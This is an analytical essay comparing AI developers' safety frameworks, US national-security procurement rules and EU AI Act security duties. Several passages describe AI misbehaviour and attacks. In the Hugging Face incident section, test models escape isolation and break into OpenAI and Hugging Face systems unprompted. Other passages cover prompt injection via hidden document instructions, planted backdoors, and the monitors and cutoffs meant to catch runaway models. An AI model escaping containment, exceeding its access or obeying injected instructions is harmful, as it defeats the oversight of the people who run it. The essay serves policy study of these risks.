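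Anthropic separates what it promises from what it recommends for every developer. If a model could do the work of the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that the model's developer have security roughly at SL4, enough to stop an ordinary operation by a leading state agency. For itself, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which it calls ASL-3. Those are weaker than SL4, since Anthropic decided in 2025 that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders.

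Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so the gain would have to be

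9 × 9 = 81

In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold depends on the overall pace of progress, so it would not be crossed if AI only made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. This makes sense for a rule meant to catch runaway acceleration. It makes less sense for deciding how well to guard a model, because a model that does half of a laboratory's research is worth stealing whether or not the laboratory is speeding up.

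OpenAI's clause on Critical models applies earliest, because it covers models still in training, even ones the company never plans to release. Its weakness is that OpenAI's own leaders decide what is sufficient and can reject the safety group's advice, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 text, objected that OpenAI hadn't yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

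Google's governance body must approve a safety case before general release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) added the recommended security levels in February 2025. In April 2026 the company raised one of its security standards and added "tracked" capability levels alongside the critical ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes both changes but calls the new section on governance thin and objects that the company still relies mainly on its own judgement.

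### How competitors entered the rules

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such protections. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened.

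Anthropic now has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. The first is when it has strong evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. The duty doesn't apply if a close competitor hasn't contained the risk, or if Anthropic can't tell. The present market looks much like this, since several companies sell models of similar ability and outsiders can't check their security. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

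OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI allowed itself to change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, and connects the change to commercial pressure. According to ConductAtlas, Google acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

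Competition is a reasonable argument against pausing training alone, because a developer that does so may lose its influence without slowing anyone else. It is a much weaker argument for relaxing the protection of weights. A developer whose weights are stolen loses its lead over whoever took them, so strong competition is a reason to spend more on security. Strict security does slow research, but leaving weights exposed is no safer when rivals are careless with theirs.

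The timing of Anthropic's rewrite is also a reason for suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its existing threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. The new policy replaced that threshold. This doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the company had already started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models because it didn't want to rely on that judgement alone. But a developer isn't firmly bound by a condition if it can rewrite the condition just as it becomes hard to meet.

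Anthropic gave a more specific reason for the 2025 change on insiders. It argued that the biological risk covered by ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal the model that they added little to the risk. But one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic is probably right that a jailbreak is more likely, but theft would be harder to undo.

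### One model released as Fable and Mythos

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which lets them do work that Fable's safeguards might block.

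The split fits a distinction that Anthropic has made since 2024. Its policy required products open to everyone to have safeguards that held up under intensive red teaming, but accepted access controls combined with monitoring for sufficiently trusted users. The current policy also allows exemptions from its filters for trusted users. A company that tests hospital networks for weaknesses may need the model to write a working attack, and a filter can't easily distinguish its request from the same request by a criminal.

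However, none of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's current policy is specifically about hacking. The biology safeguards correspond to a named threshold, but the restrictions on hacking seem to rest on the company's judgement instead. The example therefore shows that Anthropic will restrict a model, but it is weaker evidence that the published thresholds cause it to do so.

The arrangement depends on the security of both the model's weights and Mythos customers' accounts. Because both products use the same model, anyone who stole the weights could run it without Fable's safeguards and without applying for Mythos. An attacker could also break into an approved organisation and use its account, so Anthropic has to consider how well its Mythos customers protect their passwords.

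Fable is the obvious choice for the bank, but the safeguards that set it apart are designed to stop misuse by users, not attacks through hostile documents. In Fable 5.1, one of these safeguards made prompt injection easier.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing the models' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

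This was a containment failure with no outside attacker, so on a strict definition it was a safety failure rather than a security failure. It is still relevant to whether OpenAI's security was adequate, because many of the barriers that should contain a model also keep out thieves. If a program in a test environment can reach the company's internal research systems, an intruder who gets into that environment may be able to do the same. A team that misses early signs of a misbehaving model may also miss those of a spy. The comparison is limited because these models were exceptionally good at hacking and started inside OpenAI's systems, while an outsider has to break in first. The incident is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's defences against an insider or a stolen account than about its defences against a break-in from outside.

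It also exposed a problem with the order of steps in these frameworks. A developer tests a model to find out whether it needs the strictest protections, but a realistic hacking test means letting a possibly dangerous model try to hack with its safeguards reduced. The developer therefore needs containment strong enough for the worst plausible result before the test begins.

### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its leading models on research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could safely resume. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing.

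Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the company as pausing its frontier training efforts, but OpenAI's own account describes a narrower pause in which smaller training runs continued.

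The company also expanded its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run and test that used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors, a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

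OpenAI therefore wrote much of its response to a Critical model only when it thought it might have one, as the critic of its 2025 framework had feared. The framework did have some effect, because the finding about Astra triggered extra monitoring whenever that model was used with tools. But many of the new controls followed from the break-in.

These controls did not prevent every later failure. In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported further incidents and a new process for staff to report problems internally. On 20 September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and did not resume until 1 October. It had announced better isolation from the internet only a month before. The second pause suggests that those controls were weak, though it is also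 moderately good evidence that the company is willing to stop.

### The rules since October

In October 2026, US agencies published practices on incidents of this kind, but developers decide whether to follow them.

OpenAI tightened its security rules in November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers that isolate this training. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

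A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At 50 tokens a second, one copy of a model could write 1,750 tokens in that time. August's two half-hour limits could add up to an hour, enough for 180,000 tokens. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. A fast cutoff helps little if staff spend an hour deciding whether to use it. The automatic stop matters more because it works without a decision from staff.

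OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. This describes the difficulty fairly, but if full safety cases are only an aspiration, reviewers may approve a run on much weaker evidence than an aviation regulator would accept.

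### What the rules have delayed

The frameworks and the companies' judgement have led to delays. OpenAI has stopped training more than once and acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Anthropic has limited who can use Mythos. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed training.

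These decisions cost money, so the rules are hard to dismiss as publicity. But OpenAI's clearest pauses came after failures, whereas a precondition is supposed to hold a model back before anything goes wrong.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can lead its rivals to better practice by example, and that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate", so a race to match it is not worthwhile if it also speeds up the race to build more powerful models. The Hugging Face incident gives Mowshowitz some support, since a well-funded leader failed to contain its models in a test it had planned. It is less clear that rivals would have been more careful if the leader had moved more slowly.

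Companies have sometimes missed their own requirements. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days past a three-month deadline, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. The weak testing matters much more than the delay, because a model that underperforms in a test may not trigger protections it needs.

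### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes more about its decisions than a bank could learn from most suppliers. Its policy requires a risk report every three to six months, covering the protections in place and the case for continuing. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses the security of weights and the sandboxes used in training. It also includes Anthropic's confidence ratings, for example that catastrophic harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This is unusually candid, but outsiders can do little to test it, and the public version omits some material.

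Anthropic must get an outside review of a whole report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Anthropic's leadership decides whether the model is past the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also demand a review. At least 200 employees see the full report, any of whom could leak a false statement in it. Until July, the policy promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance.

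Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures. The check is not meant to judge whether the protections work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is the company's own assessment of its progress on particular goals. It reports that Anthropic met a self-imposed goal on red teaming in October, nearly three months early.

The most useful change may be that Anthropic has begun to place evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. They could see whether a control exists and whether staff get around it, which no published report can show. If they can report what they find, a ministry deciding whether to trust Anthropic with its secrets would learn more from them than from the framework. For now, Anthropic does this under a voluntary commitment, which it could change as it has changed its policy.

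## What governments require before national-security use

A developer can change its own safety rules, but it needs the government's agreement to change a government contract. A defence ministry also controls its own networks and can refuse to install a model it has already paid for. The United States publishes a fair amount about these contracts and controls, and a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon has made more details public.

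### From contract to classified network

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude reached military users. Anthropic first needed a facility clearance to support classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which can refuse a clearance, vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance.

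The cloud service that runs the model needs its own approval. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, authorised Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. Use on classified networks needs further approval. Under the Pentagon's long-standing rules, a senior "authorising official" decides whether a system may run on a network. That official can refuse, or accept known weaknesses because the mission needs the system, and so probably holds much of the practical power to waive security requirements.

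In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, under terms that ruled out some uses of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", which leaves contracting officers little room to accept such limits.

These approvals don't follow a fixed order. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025, months before it signed its own agreement with Anthropic.

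The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operations. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with that of other models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations. This account comes from Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not rebut. Realistic prompts are good for finding out whether a model can do the job, but they are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger.

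Once Claude Gov is running, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts. This keeps analysts' questions secret from Anthropic, but Anthropic also wouldn't notice if somebody started hijacking the model with a new kind of prompt injection, so the Pentagon has to watch for that itself.

### Rules from Congress and the Pentagon

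Congress sets some of the conditions in its annual defence authorisation acts. The act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. It also ordered a security framework for AI suppliers, which the Pentagon is to write into its contracts. The framework is to cover dangers such as poisoned data, tampering, theft and insider threats. A separate provision bars DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems, though the defence secretary can make exceptions for purposes such as research.

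The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires an extra review by senior officials for many autonomous weapons, both before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the legal review. The White House's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

### What NSPM-11 asks for

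NSPM-11 replaced a Biden administration memorandum and covers all agencies that do national security work. Under the heading of adoption, it orders that the most advanced models be made available "without delay". Under assurance, it requires the AI systems that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must also use testing and other measures to assure the "appropriate" confidentiality, integrity and availability of those systems.

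The memorandum makes assurance a duty, but no clause requires an agency to hold a model back until it has passed a security test. An authorising official can still treat assurance as a precondition. The deadlines suggest that the White House didn't intend to make it a general requirement. Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could bring in new models quickly, and the same 120 days to write a baseline of security practices, so faster buying didn't have to wait for the baseline.

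In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former officials Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. In his view, the government depends on models it can't build, so it uses contracts, security partnerships and competition between suppliers to gain some control over them. He takes the standard to mean that a system is secure, tested before deployment, monitored while it runs, and easy to cut off when it goes wrong. That would be a good standard, but "before deployment" is his addition, because the memorandum requires testing but doesn't specify when it must happen.

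Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden memorandum than change, particularly in the rule that commanders remain accountable for how they use AI. He is less sure that people will trust this administration to follow its own text. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. These readings are compatible, since the White House could keep the same people accountable while telling them to move faster.

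Nobody outside the government can sue to enforce the memorandum, so its effect depends largely on what ends up in contracts. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's main policies to become contract requirements.

The memorandum sets firmer rules for suppliers' conduct. Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, for instance for an urgent operation or testing, but must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum sets no pass mark for security tests, so it has no matching procedure for a model that does badly in one.

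### No off switch for the supplier

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to block, disable or degrade a system that people depend on for their missions. This addresses the risk that a supplier will cut off the ministry's document assistant during a war. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

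Agencies may meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", but a clause alone wouldn't be enough, because a supplier that runs the model on its own computers could still switch it off. To prevent this, an agency has to put the model's weights on machines the supplier can't access. According to the evidence before the District Court, Claude Gov works this way, and Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model once it is deployed. The company that owns the cloud computers might still be able to, unless the agency controls those as well.

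Agencies cannot literally satisfy the part about adversaries. Even RAND's highest security level is only meant to be one that "could plausibly" stop a highly capable state, and an enemy can always try to cut the power or the network. Agencies will presumably read this part as an instruction to make such attacks as hard as they can.

Keeping the supplier out also prevents it from repairing the model. If researchers discover a new way to hijack Claude Gov, Anthropic can't correct the weights remotely. It has to train a replacement, which then needs testing. Until the replacement is ready, the agency has to rely on its own filters and permissions.

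Suppose a supplier releases a new model every three months and an agency takes two months to approve each one. Staff get the January model in March and use it until the April model is approved in June, so for two of those three months everyone else can buy a newer model. An agency ordered to close that gap will be tempted to shorten the tests.

A model that nobody has switched off can still be partly unavailable if it refuses some prompts. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign of malice. The ministry could find such refusals before deployment by testing the assistant on real questions from its staff.

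### What has appeared since the deadline

The Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to produce the security baseline and standard methods for testing AI systems. Neither appears to be public. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because they had to submit both documents to White House officials for review before publication, and some of the test methods may be classified. But suppliers without access to the drafts can't build products to meet them.

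On 20 October, the NSA (2026) and other agencies published a related document with ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take serious actions their users didn't intend, such as moving sensitive data or breaking into other systems. The NSA thinks the advice is particularly important for people who protect national security systems. But it is voluntary and deals mainly with accidents during testing, so it is no substitute for a baseline against spies and saboteurs. The White House has also issued NSPM-12, which Edwards (2026), in *Hemant Baidwan*, describes as an update to the governance of cybersecurity for national security systems.

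NSPM-11 set the same October deadline for security partnerships with "willing" AI companies. Through these partnerships, the government could share threat intelligence, help vet employees and run joint red-team exercises. The exercises could draw on knowledge of hostile states that commercial red teams lack. The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

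### The dispute with Anthropic

The rule against disabling systems is widely seen as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The main security concern for deployed models is whether a supplier in a dispute with its customer could sabotage a model already in use.

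In a four-page memo, Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also feared that the model would degrade as the company introduced new data, and that a hostile supplier could hide biases or backdoors in it. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to the company's limits on Claude's use, which a commander under attack can't be expected to do.

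Anthropic replied that it had no way to do what Michael feared. A deployed model stays as it is until somebody replaces it, and the company can't access it. Anthropic's limits on use existed only in the contract, so it couldn't have stopped a commander who ignored them. The company also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The District Court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its argument about remote access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on a loss of trust. The court found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, and noted that they had kept negotiating with a company they supposedly considered a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after the date on the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "we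 are very close here". The court also said the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had said at a hearing in May that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

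The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

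Anthropic has much stronger evidence than the Pentagon on whether it could remotely control a deployed model. The worry that it could build a hidden bias into future models is harder to dismiss. The court noted that the Pentagon never explained why its own tests would miss such a bias, but tests do miss well-made backdoors, and a developer is in the best position to plant one. However, every supplier is in that position, and the public record contains little evidence that Anthropic intended to do this. The Pentagon could also have declined any new version it distrusted and kept the one it had tested. Its staff would have fallen behind the latest models, but Anthropic could not have changed the one they were using.

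The removal of Anthropic's products shows how hard it is to replace a supplier. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove them within 180 days, by 1 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the classified work was still being moved. The lawsuits may have slowed the removal, but a ministry that expects to change suppliers within weeks during a crisis is probably too optimistic.

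In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI technology on classified networks. Having several suppliers protects availability if one leaves or fails. It does less to protect integrity, because attacks that work on one company's model often work on another's, and each new supplier gives spies another company to infiltrate.

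### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, also from June 2026, covers models before developers share them with anyone else. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order tells a small group of national security officials to create classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work. A model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily.

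The head start could help defenders, because the government and then its trusted partners could use the model to find flaws in their own systems before the public gets it. Thirty days is also longer than the three weeks that any outside tester had with GPT-5. But it is a maximum, and an agency might get much less.

The order, like the developers' own frameworks, is about how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands, so the ministry would still need to test separately whether the model resists attack.

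The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Outsiders lack the knowledge or access to catch a mistake. If the threshold is too high, a model that can break into hospitals might go on sale without the government seeing it first, and the public couldn't find out why because the tests are classified. The federation also criticises the lack of published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, a status that determines who gets the most capable models first.

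It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres have secure buildings, experienced staff and no financial dependence on AI developers, but they depend on the government, and several already work for the agencies whose judgement they would check. They would be more likely to catch technical errors than to resist pressure from the NSA. Their assessments would still be an improvement, and publishing the criteria for partners seems easy, since it wouldn't reveal anything about the classified tests.

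### A Senate bill on models already in use

Most of these conditions apply before a model enters service. In October 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require continued checks on suppliers afterwards. It would generally cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

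Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models, who can access the weights and the training process, and whether anyone has stolen or sabotaged anything. They would also have to report any cases of models evading safeguards or acting without being prompted. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete, and report any national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it.

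The bill would give companies seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, counted from when they discover that the problem is material. A company that was slow to reach that conclusion could wait much longer without breaking the rule. A small firm with a $20 million contract would fall below the bill's threshold, but might handle equally secret data. The bill is mainly about reporting, and the security guidance it calls for would be voluntary.

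Even so, the Pentagon would learn from it about thefts and break-ins that testing a model can't reveal. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main directive on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI systems from planning to disposal and makes named senior officers responsible for how each part of the ministry uses AI. Projects with the most serious ethical risks need more senior approval. JSP 936 puts more emphasis than NSPM-11 on showing that a system is dependable before people rely on it, although each project team is still responsible for most of the detailed security work.

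NATO's published requirements are broader, because its members buy most of their own equipment. In 2021 the alliance agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. The reliability principle requires testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, so testing the document assistant on published tenders wouldn't clear it for field reports. Another principle requires that users be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's revised 2024 strategy called for a shared approach to testing across the alliance, but each country still decides what counts as a pass.

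China has published diplomatic positions on military AI but little about what its armed forces require from suppliers. In a 2021 position paper for a United Nations meeting on weapons, it called for better security evaluation of AI and for weapons that people can suspend at any time. This resembles American and NATO language on control. Without the Chinese military's purchasing rules or test results, outsiders can't tell whether a Chinese supplier has to prove that its system meets these standards before it goes into service.

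## What laws require of commercial AI systems

Laws can require a company that sells AI to secure a system before selling it, publicly describe how it protects its models, or report incidents. Only the first requirement makes security a condition of sale, because a developer can honestly describe weak security and release its model anyway. The European Union has enacted a requirement of the first kind but postponed much of it until December 2027 or later. American states have so far relied on disclosure and incident reports.

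### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main security requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or deciding who gets a loan. It exempts systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a version of the document assistant built only for the ministry.

The bank's version is harder to classify. A system meant to assess a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that only prepares documents for a loan officer may be exempt, unless it profiles the applicants. The possible exemption gives the supplier a reason to call its product a summariser, although a false summary can lead the bank to reject an application just as a low credit score can.

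The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

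The list doesn't mention prompt injection, but the general duty should still cover it, because a loan applicant who hides instructions in a PDF is an outsider trying to alter the assistant's output.

Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier must have it assessed and declare that it meets the requirements. Suppliers of lending systems do this assessment themselves. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may need a check by an outside body. The supplier of a lending system must therefore comply with Article 15 before selling it, but the evidence of compliance may come entirely from the supplier. The instructions supplied with the system must describe the level of cybersecurity that the supplier tested, so the bank can at least question that.

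Regulators can check later. If one company makes both the model and the assistant, the EU's AI Office generally supervises the assistant, with exceptions for some sectors that have their own supervisors. Its officials can enter business premises, examine records and order the company to give them access to the system. A company that refuses to cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. With annual turnover of €10 billion, that would be

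(€10,000,000,000 / 365) × 0.05 ≈ €1.4 million a day

### The new dates

These supervisory powers and a new timetable come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

| Security duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Largest general-purpose models (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as lending and hiring (Article 15) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
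| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Article 15) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system put on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the requirements unless its design later changes significantly. For example, a supplier that first sells a lending assistant in November 2027 can still sell the same version in 2030 without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

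The exemption could discourage security improvements, because a redesign that made the assistant harder to hijack might trigger the full requirements. If regulators treat a new model as a significant change, the exemption probably won't protect many products built on language models for long, since suppliers often replace the underlying models.

### The missing security standard

The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. If a supplier follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the part of the Act that the standard covers. To become harmonised, a standard must pass a review of whether it accurately reflects the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission then lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

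Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards together. In October 2025 they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a supplier organises and documents its work, so following it doesn't show that an AI assistant can resist malicious instructions in a document.

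The more relevant standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is still a draft. It sets out measures for preventing, detecting and recovering from each attack listed in Article 15. It also has clauses on red teaming, on how much testers should assume the attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. The measures for the listed attacks fill about eleven pages and the clause on threats to generative models fills about one, a balance that suits an image classifier better than an assistant that reads email from strangers.

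Public comments on the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, closed on 15 July, according to *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a page from DIN, Germany's standards body. CEN-CENELEC's listing for the standard gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. The quality management standard took about three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would become usable in mid-April, about seven and a half months before the lending rules apply. But the draft went out for comment more than eight months late, and another delay that long would leave no time before the rules apply.

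### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) already applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. It requires developers to attack their own models in documented tests, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". They must also provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 requires developers to protect the weights even if no customer uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

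The European Commission's *Recital 114* says that developers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". A recital explains a law but is not binding. Article 55 is best described as requiring developers to have done this work by release. No official has to approve the results before then, but a regulator may ask about the work later.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes a July 2025 code of practice as an adequate voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Developers that sign the code's security chapter must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They must also send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. Naming the attackers improves on the Act's general requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity, because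 outsiders can then ask whether the protections match the threat. But the code doesn't require protection against the most capable states, and following it doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard does.

### The British code and the European standard

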